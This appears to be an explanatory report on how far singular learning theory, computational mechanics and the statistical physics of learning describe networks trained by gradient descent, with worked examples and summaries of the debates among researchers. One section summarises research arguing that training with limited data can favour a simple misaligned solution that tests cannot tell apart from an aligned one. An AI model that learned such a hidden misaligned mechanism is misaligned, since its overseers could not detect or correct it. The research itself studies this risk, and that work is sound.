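# How far theories of idealized learners apply to neural networks trained by gradient descent

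## What do the three theories assume about the learner, and what does real training do?

Researchers use singular learning theory, computational mechanics and the statistical physics of learning to explain what neural networks learn. Each theory began with an idealized learner that nobody trains in practice, and its theorems hold for that learner. Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner as it receives more and more data. Computational mechanics describes a predictor that makes the best possible use of everything it has seen. The statistical physics of learning describes networks so large that chance fluctuations average out. Real networks are finite. Their training starts from one random setting of the weights, takes noisy steps toward lower loss, and usually stops when the budget runs out. Finding out how far the theorems apply to these networks takes both mathematics and experiments.

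### Training and Bayesian inference

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next.

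Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little the opposite way. Doing this over the whole data set would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random batch of examples each time:

θ ← θ − η ∇L_B(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L_B for the loss on the batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) splits this update into a downhill step along the full gradient and noise, since the batch gradient equals the full gradient on average. Adam, a popular relative of SGD, also keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and takes smaller steps where those gradients have been large. Its usual variant, AdamW, also shrinks every weight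 slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every parameter setting instead of looking for the best one. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. It then multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability that setting gives to the data, and rescales the results to sum to one. The resulting distribution is the posterior.

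Suppose a model of a coin has one parameter, the chance of heads, and two candidate settings, 0.5 and 0.8, with equal prior weight. Ten tosses give seven heads. The probability of that sequence is 0.00098 under 0.5 and 0.00168 under 0.8, so the posterior puts 37% on 0.5 and 63% on 0.8. An optimizer returns only 0.8, the better fit. A learner that samples from the posterior has a 63% chance of returning 0.8. A full Bayesian predictor averages over both settings and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.69. A tempered posterior multiplies the weight of the data by a constant, the inverse temperature. With an inverse temperature of one half, the ten tosses count as five, and the posterior puts 43% on 0.5 and 57% on 0.8.

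In a neural network, many parameter settings can compute the same function. Suppose ten settings behaved like the fair coin and one like the biased coin, all with equal prior weight. After the ten tosses, the fair-coin settings would together hold 85% of the posterior despite their worse fit. After a hundred tosses with seventy heads, the biased-coin setting would hold 96%. The posterior depends on both how well a function fits the data and how many settings compute it (or, for continuous parameters, their volume), and fit matters more as the data grow.

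### Three idealized learners

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory assumes that the learner is the posterior of a fixed model as the number of examples grows without bound. A model is singular when many parameter settings give the same function, so that the usual Gaussian approximation at the best fit fails. Neural networks easily meet this condition. For example, if a network multiplies a hidden unit's output by zero, the weights that feed the unit can take any value without changing the function. The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, an exponent that measures how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the allowed excess loss goes to zero. A smaller coefficient means that more parameter settings are near-optimal. The theory uses the coefficient to predict the error on new data and the free energy, which is minus the log of the total posterior weight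 of a region of parameter space.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, says the theory holds exactly for Bayesian learning but not directly for SGD. Researchers still apply it to trained networks, using the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is the same exponent computed in a neighbourhood of one parameter setting. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) presents the LLC as one of the ideas that make this transfer possible. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says the theory's account of learning in stages has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its relation to the stages that appear in SGD training is conjectural.

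Computational mechanics involves no parameters and no training. James Crutchfield and colleagues introduced it in the late 1980s to describe structure in physical processes, and Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) supplied the main proofs in *Computational Mechanics*. They consider a stationary source of symbols, one whose statistics do not change over time, and an observer who has seen the whole infinite past. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. A predictor that stores only the current causal state predicts as well as one that stores the whole past, and no equally accurate predictor needs less memory. A fair coin has one causal state because past flips do not help predict future ones. A strictly alternating sequence has two, and one bit of memory is enough to predict it with certainty.

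The theory therefore predicts how much memory an optimal predictor needs and the lowest error that any predictor can reach. In *Taxonomy of Prediction*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) identify this lowest error with the entropy rate, the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains once the past is known. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) recently connected the theory to neural networks. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, they looked for belief states inside transformers, the architecture behind present language models. A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the data source, given the symbols so far.

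The statistical physics of learning applies to networks the methods physicists built for spin glasses, disordered magnets with very many interacting parts, where averages become predictable as the system grows. The calculations give typical errors, and often sharp transitions between kinds of learning as the amount of data changes. In the commonly used teacher-student model, one network generates the labels and another of known form learns them. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, let the width of the network grow in proportion to the input dimension, and the number of examples in proportion to the number of parameters. They calculate the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest average error any learner could reach given the data and full knowledge of how the data were generated. They state explicitly that their theory does not describe how learning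 happens during training.

Another branch studies networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where the equations simplify. Some of this work follows gradient descent step by step, so "statistical physics" covers more than one kind of idealized learner.

### An actual training run

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a recent large run. The developers trained on 45 trillion tokens in batches of 100.6 million, or about 447,000 updates. They raised the learning rate from zero to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps, held it there until 28 trillion tokens, lowered it tenfold by 40 trillion, and then kept it constant to the end. They used Muon, a newer optimizer, for most weight matrices, AdamW for some other parameters, and a separate rule for the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a similar tenfold decay over 33 trillion tokens for its larger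 model, but the batch size also grew during training, up to 94.4 million tokens.

Other developers follow the same pattern with different choices. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training with AdamW on 7.1 trillion tokens, where the learning rate again rises for 2,000 steps and then decays tenfold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the learning rate starts low because the running averages in Adam-type methods are unreliable at first.

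*Olmo 3* (2025) openly documents how its models were trained. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its main stage, in about 1.4 million updates. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a learning-rate schedule designed for the same 5.93 trillion tokens, but the developers stopped it at 5.5 trillion. They then ran a shorter second stage twice, with the data in different orders, and averaged the resulting weights. This makes the final model slightly less dependent on a single training path, but averaging two end points that share a main stage is still far from averaging over a posterior.

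Runs like these often pass over the data about once. The Pythia models, an open suite, saw about 300 billion tokens. According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), that is just under one pass over the original data set, or about one and a half passes over the version with duplicates removed. In a single pass, the number of examples seen grows with the number of steps, so training time resembles the sample size in a Bayesian theory. The resemblance is loose because a posterior reweights every setting by all the data so far, while SGD uses each example for one small update and then discards it.

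### Five differences

These runs differ from the idealized learners in five ways, and a theory can match practice in one of these respects but not in another.

| Difference | Singular learning theory | Computational mechanics | Statistical physics of learning | Real training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling or optimizing | Posterior over all settings | Neither; no parameters | Usually a posterior; some branches follow gradient descent | One path of SGD, Adam or a relative |
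| Amount of data | Grows without bound for a fixed model | Source known exactly | Often grows in a fixed ratio to parameters | One finite budget |
| Size of the system | Finite and fixed | No limit on memory | Infinite | Finite and fixed |
| Quality of prediction | Bayesian average over the posterior | Optimal | Bayes-optimal in teacher-student calculations | Whatever the run achieves |
| Stopping point | Equilibrium | No training to stop | Equilibrium, or any time in dynamical theories | End of the budget |

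Sampling and optimizing are most alike in Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. Its long-run distribution is a tempered posterior, and SGLD is its mini-batch version. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) uses this connection to interpret one set of equations both as Bayesian inference and as the end state of SGLD. SGD's own noise comes from the choice of batch. Huang and Deng describe this noise as stronger in some directions than others and dependent on the current parameters, so SGD need not settle into an equilibrium like that of Langevin dynamics. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) sees little reason in advance to expect SGD to prefer singular solutions, although he finds growing empirical evidence that it does.

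The assumption about training time is separate from the one about noise. An SGLD run that stops early has the right noise but has not reached the posterior, and running SGD forever does not correct its noise. *Lecture notes* (2026) states that treating a network as Bayesian in effect assumes that Langevin training has continued until the weights reach equilibrium. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that taking the noise to zero and the training time to infinity can give different results depending on the order. If the loss has two valleys, for instance, parameters trained without noise stay forever in the valley where they started. With a little noise and unlimited time, they visit both, and the starting point stops mattering. In practice, the training budget determines when training stops. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026), for example,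 computes the number of steps from a token budget and the batch size.

The same paper takes 20 training tokens per parameter as the reference for the best use of computing power. Barbier and colleagues cite this kind of scaling, in which parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, as a reason to think that large language models are in a regime similar to theirs. But the ratio varies a good deal in practice, and the smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on about 850 tokens per parameter, some forty times the reference. A single run has one number of examples and one number of parameters, so it can't settle whether "unlimited data for a fixed model" or "data and model growing together" is the better approximation. Similarly, a formula that becomes exact at infinite width is not guaranteed to be accurate at the width of an actual network.

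Computational mechanics must assume that the learner predicts optimally. This assumption also matters for teacher-student calculations, where Barbier and colleagues report that training algorithms can get stuck at sub-optimal solutions even when there is enough data to do better.

### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment researchers, who try to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, care which of many equally good solutions training produces. The reason, according to Levine, is that two networks can fit the same data by different internal mechanisms and behave differently on new kinds of input, and a test drawn from the training distribution cannot distinguish them. Inspecting the weights may not help either. Watanabe warns in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) that the role of a parameter in a singular model is not uniquely determined,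 so checking it does not reveal whether learning followed the designer's intention.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) draws a warning from the theory. With limited data, the posterior can favour a simple, misaligned solution over a complex, aligned one with slightly lower loss, much as it favoured the ten fair-coin settings above. It switches to the aligned solution only with more data. To apply this to real systems, the paper hypothesizes that SGD finds the parameters the posterior prefers, with later training steps corresponding to larger samples. It also acknowledges that the parameters SGD finds need not be the most probable ones. If gradient descent selects solutions by some other rule, this mechanism does not apply, and the worry about simple shortcuts would need other support.

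## What does singular learning theory prove, and how much data does it need?

The learning coefficient and the free energy formula are the basis for the claim that a posterior can favour a simple, misaligned solution until there is enough data. Watanabe's theorem does not give a sample size at which the formula becomes accurate, and critics doubt that real networks are ever trained on enough data to reach that point.

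### The learning coefficient

Suppose a model has one parameter w, and its excess loss (the loss above the lowest value the model can reach) is K(w) = w². The settings with excess loss of at most ε fill an interval of width 2√ε. When ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, this interval shrinks 100-fold, from 0.02 to 0.0002. If K(w) = w⁴ instead, the width is 2ε^(1/4), and it shrinks only 10-fold, from 0.2 to 0.02. The exponents of ε, 1/2 and 1/4, are the learning coefficients of the two losses.

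With more parameters, the theory uses the prior probability V(ε) of all settings whose excess loss is at most ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and logarithms are natural. Levine gives an example that needs the extra logarithm, K(a, b) = a²b², with a and b between −1 and 1. This loss is zero along both axes. The low-loss region covers 5.6% of the square when ε is 10⁻⁴ and 0.10% when it is 10⁻⁸, so it shrinks about 55-fold. For an ordinary bowl, a² + b², the region would shrink 10,000-fold. The learning coefficient is 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for Levine's example, which has m = 2.

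Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to neural networks, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that if the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of squares, the coefficient is half the number of squares. With ten parameters, the coefficient is 5 if all of them affect the loss near the minimum and 4 if only eight do. A model with d parameters and a single bowl-shaped minimum therefore has λ = d/2. For less simple cases, Watanabe lists rules for combining two loss terms that have separate parameters. The coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, and the coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two.

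The coefficient need not be a multiple of one half. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) gives the example of a learner that fits a mixture of two bell curves to data from a single bell curve. The model has three parameters, so counting them would give 3/2, but the true value is 3/4.

### The free energy formula

Let n be the number of examples, w₀ a best setting of the parameters, and L_n(w₀) its average loss on those examples. Watanabe's theorem gives the free energy of the posterior:

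F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1)

The last term is a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The λ log n term comes from the prior volume of the settings with nearly the lowest loss. The posterior multiplies the prior weight of each setting by roughly e^(−nK(w)), so settings with excess loss well above 1/n contribute little. The rest have a prior volume of about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n. For a single bowl-shaped minimum, this term becomes (d/2) log n, the complexity penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians have long used to compare models.

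The same coefficient controls prediction. Let G_n be the average extra loss of the Bayesian predictor on new data, compared with a predictor that knows the true distribution. If the model can represent that distribution exactly, then

E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n)

where o(1/n) stands for terms that shrink faster than 1/n. With λ = 50 and 10,000 examples, the extra loss is about 0.005. The two formulas fit together because the expected error equals the growth in free energy when one more example arrives, after subtracting the unavoidable uncertainty in the data. The difference between λ log(n+1) and λ log n is about λ/n.

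This simple result applies to a predictor that averages over the whole untempered posterior. At an inverse temperature β, Watanabe gives the expected error as ((λ − ν)/β + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much predictions on individual examples vary across the settings in the posterior. ν also affects the error of a learner that draws one setting at random, which is closer to a trained network. So even in the Bayesian theory, a small λ alone does not guarantee good predictions from a single network.

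### A switch near 48,600 examples

Suppose the posterior can concentrate in either of two regions. Region A has an excess loss of 0.01 and a learning coefficient of 5. Region B has no excess loss but a learning coefficient of 50. If we ignore the smaller terms and the loss common to both regions, the free energy is 0.01n + 5 log n for A and 50 log n for B.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
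|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 345 |
| 10,000 | 146 | 461 |
| 48,600 | 540 | 540 |
| 100,000 | 1,058 | 576 |

The posterior favors whichever of A and B has the lower free energy, and each unit of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. At 10,000 examples the posterior is almost entirely in A, and at 100,000 it is almost entirely in B. Near the point where the two free energies are equal, only about 1,000 more examples raise B's share from 1% to 99%.

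The posterior also switches from A to B later than is best for prediction. The learner's expected error would be 0.01 + 5/n if it stayed in A and 50/n in B. B therefore predicts better from 4,500 examples on, but the posterior stays in A until n is more than ten times that. Watanabe points out more generally that the region with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalization error.

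The bounded remainder could change these numbers a lot. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) gives it as a random quantity of constant order, which means only that it does not grow with n. If B's remainder exceeded A's by 100, the switch would come at about 59,500 examples, and a difference of 500 would delay it to about 102,000. Differences of this size are plausible, since a coefficient of 50 corresponds to a hundred well-determined directions, each of which adds something to the constant. Murfet told Filan that the unknown lower-order terms could prevent such switches from appearing even in toy systems.

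Researchers can calculate the coefficients for some small networks instead of assuming them. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives formulas for the coefficients in shallow networks with quadratic units and uses them to compare solutions that memorize the training data with solutions that generalize.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes independent examples from one fixed distribution, parameters confined to a closed and bounded set, and a smooth prior. The benefit of singularity also depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice, removes that benefit because it gives zero weight to singular points. Watanabe notes that λ is then at least d/2.

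The loss must also be real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every parameter setting. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) still lists this condition, for the logarithm of the ratio between the true and modelled probabilities. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, generally violate it. Replacing each ReLU with a very close smooth curve does not necessarily preserve the coefficient λ. For example, the loss |w| has λ = 1, but √(w² + δ²) − δ, which stays within δ of |w| everywhere, has λ = 1/2 for every positive δ. *My impression of singular learning theory*, a forum post that started a long debate, raises this as a serious weakness. Standard approximation theorems guarantee that a function's values stay close, but not that its singularities are preserved.

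Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, gives a two-parameter example, the loss min(|x|, |y|). Like a²b², it is zero along both axes, but the region where it is below ε consists of two strips of even width, so the area isn't concentrated where they cross. About 10% of the region lies within 0.1 of the origin in both coordinates, however small ε becomes. For a²b², the same share is 18% when ε is 10⁻⁴, 55% at 10⁻⁸ and 76% at 10⁻¹⁶. The posterior therefore concentrates at the singular point in the analytic case, but so slowly that the limiting result can require a very large amount of data to be a good approximation.

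The model must either contain the true distribution, which makes the problem realizable, or satisfy a weaker condition on variance. This condition concerns the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the best setting w₀ and another setting w give to an example. The variance of this log ratio must be at most a constant times its mean. The condition fails, for example, when the data are tosses of a fair coin but the model allows only chances of heads up to 0.4 or from 0.6 upward. The settings 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good on average, so the mean log ratio between them is zero, but its variance is not, because every toss favours one or the other. After 10,000 tosses, the difference in their log probabilities is typically around 40, and it grows like √n, much faster than any multiple of log n.

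*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) states that the condition holds if the truth is realizable or the model is regular, with one bowl-shaped best fit, but not in general if the truth is unrealizable and the model is singular. A language model is surely singular, and nobody expects it to contain the exact distribution of human text. The condition is therefore not guaranteed in the case of most practical interest, and without it the free energy can grow differently.

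Finally, the number of parameters stays fixed while n goes to infinity. Watanabe himself writes that even a huge sample is "far smaller than the infinity for the deep neural network". According to Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, most existing results therefore do not apply directly to overparameterized models, which have more parameters than they need to fit the data. They prove a bound for finite n instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average excess loss over a suitably tempered posterior is at most a fixed multiple of

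(λ log n − (m−1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C)/n

where C does not depend on n. The proof replaces the older technical conditions with one on how widely the losses vary, which covers squared error with bounded predictions and well-behaved noise.

The main limitation is the size of C. Wang and Yang analyze a learner that recovers a matrix from noisy entries by multiplying two thinner matrices. Suppose the target is a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 4 (four independent components) and the learner allows for rank 20. The learner has 4,000 parameters, and their formula gives λ = 1,128, well below half the parameter count. With a billion observations, λ log n is about 23,000, while the upper bound on C is about 850,000 times an unspecified multiplier. The true value of C may be much smaller, but the learning coefficient λ contributes little to the guarantee here, and that would change only with an unrealistic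 amount of data.

### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Skalse accepts the theorems but denies that they explain why neural networks generalize. A network with 500,000 parameters can fit 50,000 images of handwritten digits in many ways, most of which fail on new images, yet training usually finds one that works. People who use singular learning theory to explain this sometimes argue that the posterior prefers low coefficients, that low coefficients mean simple functions, and that simple functions generalize. Skalse attacks the middle step with this model:

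f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the single data point (1, 1). The constant 1, intuitively the simplest, requires the product of five parameters to be exactly 1, while x⁴ fixes only θ₁ and leaves more freedom in the rest. Skalse concludes that x⁴ has the lowest coefficient, so the learner is biased toward the most complicated of the five functions.

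Watanabe's rules show that this is not quite right. Suppose the data cover many values of x, so that the loss behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the polynomial's five coefficients. Each squared error adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, whether the parameters that produce that polynomial coefficient multiply to zero or to one. The learning coefficient is therefore 5/2 for all five functions, but the multiplicity differs. It is 11 when the target is x⁴ and 7 when the target is 1, which makes the free energy for x⁴ lower by 4 log log n, or about 9 at 10,000 examples. With only the one data point, all five functions lie on the same smooth surface of perfect fits, so they have the same learning coefficient and the same multiplicity.

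A smaller example fixes the flaw in the argument. Let f(x) = ax⁴ + b³. If the target is x⁴, the best b is zero, the loss grows like b⁶ in that direction, and λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the target is the constant 1, then λ = 1. The more complicated function has the lower coefficient because of how the model encodes it. Skalse calls his own example artificial and expects low coefficients to go with simple functions in real neural networks. But he argues that this is an extra assumption about how parameters map to functions, which the theorems do not establish.

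In his reply, Murfet separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data points can generalize. In the digits example, a regular model would have λ = 250,000, and λ/n would be 5, which is worse than guessing among ten digits (a loss of 2.3). If λ were 500, λ/n would be 0.01. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this question, if the large-n limit, the variance condition and the Bayesian description are good enough in practice. The second question is why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. Murfet grants that the theory has no deep answer to this and only reduces it to the question of why networks have low λ on such data. Skalse answered that this was exactly his criticism.

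Skalse and Murfet still disagree about how much the reduction matters. Skalse argues that classical learning theory already explains generalization with unlimited data, and that the puzzle is generalization from small samples. Murfet replies that the link between λ and error is not trivial, and that λ measures how much more information it takes, within a given model, to refine a nearly correct parameter setting. It was never meant to measure simplicity in the abstract.

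An earlier bound for ReLU networks, used by Wang and Yang, partly answers the question of how much data is needed. It shows that λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function, however large the trained network is. For example, if a network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output is enough, it has 61 parameters, so λ is at most 30.5 even for a learner with 1,000 hidden units and 12,001 parameters. Large networks can therefore learn from relatively little data when a small network can compute the true function, at least in the Bayesian limit. Whether natural data resemble the output of small networks is an empirical question. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists exact values or bounds for other architectures, including deep linear and three-layer networks, but these are much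 simpler than a transformer.

### Vaintrob's finite-size objection

Dmitry Vaintrob accepts more of the theory than Skalse does. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts that a Bayesian description of learning is reasonable and that the theorem holds for large enough n, but he doubts that singularities describe even Bayesian learning at the sizes people care about.

Part of his argument is that almost any small change to a singular loss removes the singularity, apart from what generic symmetries of the network preserve. Such changes are everywhere in practice. For example, a network may only approximate the function that would make the loss singular, or its arithmetic may have limited precision. Consider K(w) = w⁴ + 0.0001w². The quadratic term dominates close to zero, so the learning coefficient λ is 1/2. But as ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, the interval where K(w)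 < ε shrinks 3.2-fold, almost exactly as it would for w⁴ alone. The interval's scaling begins to shift toward the true exponent of 1/2 only around ε = 10⁻⁸. Since ε corresponds roughly to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, a learner with far fewer than 100 million examples behaves as if λ were 1/4.

This toy case supports Vaintrob's view that the limit can give the wrong number. It also shows that a nearly singular loss can act like a singular one over a wide range of sample sizes. Vaintrob allows for this and asks when some singular loss approximates the real one well enough. He says the theorem's guarantee needs, in the worst case, a number of examples exponential in some power of the parameter count, but that worst cases often do not occur in practice.

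Vaintrob's matrix example is meant to show that the approximation fails in a realistic case. A learner multiplies two matrices to match a target, much as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to adjust large networks with less computation. The target's singular values measure the strength of its independent components. If all but a few are exactly zero, the loss has a useful singularity. In real weight matrices, Vaintrob reports, most singular values instead follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5, so there is no gap between large values and negligible ones. He says that setting the small ones to zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, but he leaves out the calculation.

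Wang and Yang's formula allows a rough check. The 100 × 100 target of rank 4 had λ = 1,128. If sixteen more components are tiny but not zero, the target has rank 20 and λ rises to 1,800, however tiny they are. The lower value is the better guide until n is large enough to reveal the weak components. Leaving out a component raises the loss in proportion to the square of its singular value, so the data needed to justify including it grow as one over that square, ignoring logarithms. If the fifth singular value were 100 times smaller than the fourth, the rank-4 description would hold while n grew 10,000-fold. Under a power law with α = 0.4, it would hold only while n grew by about 20%. The effective coefficient would then keep rising with n, and no single value would describe the learner for long. This supports Vaintrob's conclusion about matrices without a gap, though a large network also has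 other sources of degeneracy.

The other example is modular addition, in which a network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. Vaintrob cites an analysis that uses mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces interactions among neurons with their average effect. To a first approximation, each neuron's weights are drawn at random from the same distribution, and the neurons' combined output is nearly correct because their individual errors average out. Experiments with Langevin dynamics confirmed the analysis's predictions. In this approximation, each neuron adds a fixed amount to the leading term of the free energy. That term comes from an integral over the weight distribution, not from the volume around a singularity.

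Vaintrob also points out that the resulting coefficient is not a rational number, whereas learning coefficients always are, as *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009) confirms. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a quantity measured at finite n need not equal its limiting value, and no experiment can tell a rational number from an irrational one. A better argument is that the two results take their limits in different orders. The mean-field result holds while n is below some exponential in the number of neurons, and Watanabe's holds when n grows without bound for a fixed network. Both can be true, but in a wide network Watanabe's result may need more data than anyone will ever have.

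### Singularities at a finite resolution

In his exchange with Skalse, Murfet said that only experiments can settle whether the large-n formulas work at realistic sizes, and that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in toy models. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) measured how the coefficient scales with problem difficulty in polynomial models, low-rank linear networks and low-rank autoencoders, which compress their input and reconstruct it. Some of the experiments reproduced known scaling laws, but others departed from the theory.

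*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) is the closest singular learning theorists have come to answering Vaintrob, though it was not written as a reply to him. Chen and Murfet split the statistics of text into patterns of different strengths, which they call modes. Under stated assumptions, they prove that the usual estimates of the local learning coefficient are insensitive to modes below a threshold that depends on the data. The estimates therefore describe the loss for an "effective" distribution with the weak patterns removed. Sampling at a higher inverse temperature brings out finer structure.

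On this account, researchers do not measure the exact singularity in Watanabe's theorem, but their measurements can still be informative. For example, a coarse measurement of the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w² would correctly find that it behaves as if its learning coefficient were close to 1/4. The power-law matrices remain a problem because they have no gap between strong and weak components, so there is no natural cutoff and the result depends on how coarse the measurement is. Vaintrob also values many of these measurements but prefers to describe them with terms from physics, such as heat capacity, that do not imply a singularity.

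## When does the noise of SGD act like sampling from a posterior?

A trained network is a draw from a posterior only if the noise in training has certain properties. Langevin noise, which is equally strong in every direction and at every parameter setting, has them, but the batch noise in SGD does not. Some theorists prove results for Langevin noise, where singular learning theory applies directly. Others study noise closer to that of SGD, under which training can favour different solutions.

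### Why Langevin dynamics settles into a posterior

A step of Langevin dynamics is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) + √(2ηT) ξ

Here L is the average loss over the n training examples, ξ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every parameter, and T is a constant called the temperature. Imagine a huge number of copies of the network, each with its own noise, and let p(θ) be the density of copies near θ. Two flows change this density. The gradient carries copies downhill, which is a flow of −p∇L. The noise spreads copies from crowded places to emptier ones, which is a flow of −T∇p. If the steps are small, the density stops changing once the two flows cancel everywhere:

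p∇L + T∇p = 0

Dividing by p gives ∇log p = −∇L/T, and the solution is p(θ) ∝ e^(−L(θ)/T).

With log loss, the probability of the whole data set is e^(−nL). A temperature of 1/n therefore gives the posterior for a flat prior, and a temperature of 1/(nβ) gives the tempered posterior with inverse temperature β. Adding −T log φ(θ) to the loss includes a prior φ. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, this term acts as weight decay.

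The derivation works only if T is the same in every direction. If the noise is twice as strong in one direction as in another, log p would have to fall at different rates relative to the loss in the two directions, and usually no function p can satisfy both conditions. The density may still settle, but to a different distribution, in which copies circulate steadily instead of their movements balancing at each point.

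*Isotropic SGD* (Franzese, Candela and colleagues, 2020) shows that noisy gradient descent still has the exact posterior as its stationary distribution if noisier directions get proportionally smaller steps and the total noise does not vary with θ. SGLD, which adds Gaussian noise to batch gradients, meets these conditions only as the learning rate η goes to zero. The variance of the added noise is proportional to η and that of the batch noise to η², so the added noise dominates when η is small enough, but the parameters then move very slowly.

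### Batch noise in a quadratic bowl

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) calculated where SGD settles with a constant learning rate and no added noise. They assumed that the batch noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is constant near the minimum, that the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, and that the loss is quadratic and curves upward in every direction.

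Their result is easy to derive in one direction. Let the loss be ½aθ², where a is the curvature, and let c be the variance of the gradient from a single example. A batch of S examples reduces this variance to c/S. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa and adds noise of variance η²c/S, so the variance v of the parameter stops changing when

v = (1 − ηa)²v + η²c/S

For small steps, v ≈ ηc/(2Sa). The posterior variance is 1/(na), which does not depend on c at all.

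Suppose there are 10,000 examples, the batch size is 100, the learning rate is 0.01, and two directions have curvatures 1 and 10. Let the variance of the per-example gradients equal the curvature in each direction, as it does for log loss at the best fit when the model contains the true distribution. The posterior variances are then 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, but SGD has a variance of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ in both directions. In the steep direction, the gradient pulls the parameter back ten times as hard, but its noise variance is also ten times as large, so the two effects cancel. SGD therefore resembles a tempered posterior with inverse temperature 2 in the flat direction and 0.2 in the steep direction.

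The same formula shows how various changes to the algorithm would affect the result:

| Method | Variance at curvature 1 (× 10⁻⁵) | Variance at curvature 10 (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 10 | 1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| SGD, best single learning rate (0.0036) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| SGD, steps divided by the square root of the noise variance | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| SGD, steps divided by the noise variance | 10 | 1 |
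| SGLD, learning rate 0.01 | 15 | 6 |
| SGLD, learning rate 0.0002 | 10.1 | 1.1 |

The "best" single learning rate comes from Mandt and colleagues' formula for minimizing the KL divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only for identical distributions. Tuning the learning rate lowers the divergence from 1.29 to 0.55 here but cannot change the shape of the distribution. Mandt and colleagues show that momentum also leaves the shape unchanged and only rescales the variance, so a momentum of 0.9 has the same effect as a learning rate ten times as large.

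Mandt and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, SGD samples from the exact posterior if the step in each direction is divided by the noise variance in that direction. In this example, the learning rates would be 0.02 in the flat direction and 0.002 in the steep one. A real network would need the inverse of the full noise covariance, a matrix with one row for every parameter. Franzese and colleagues point out that many of this matrix's eigenvalues are almost zero, which makes inverting it problematic. Adam divides steps by roughly the square root of the noise variance once the average gradient is small. If its scaling stayed fixed and the two directions lined up with two parameters, Adam would come closer to the posterior than plain SGD does, but its variance in the flat direction would be about 3 times its variance in the steep one, instead of 10 times.

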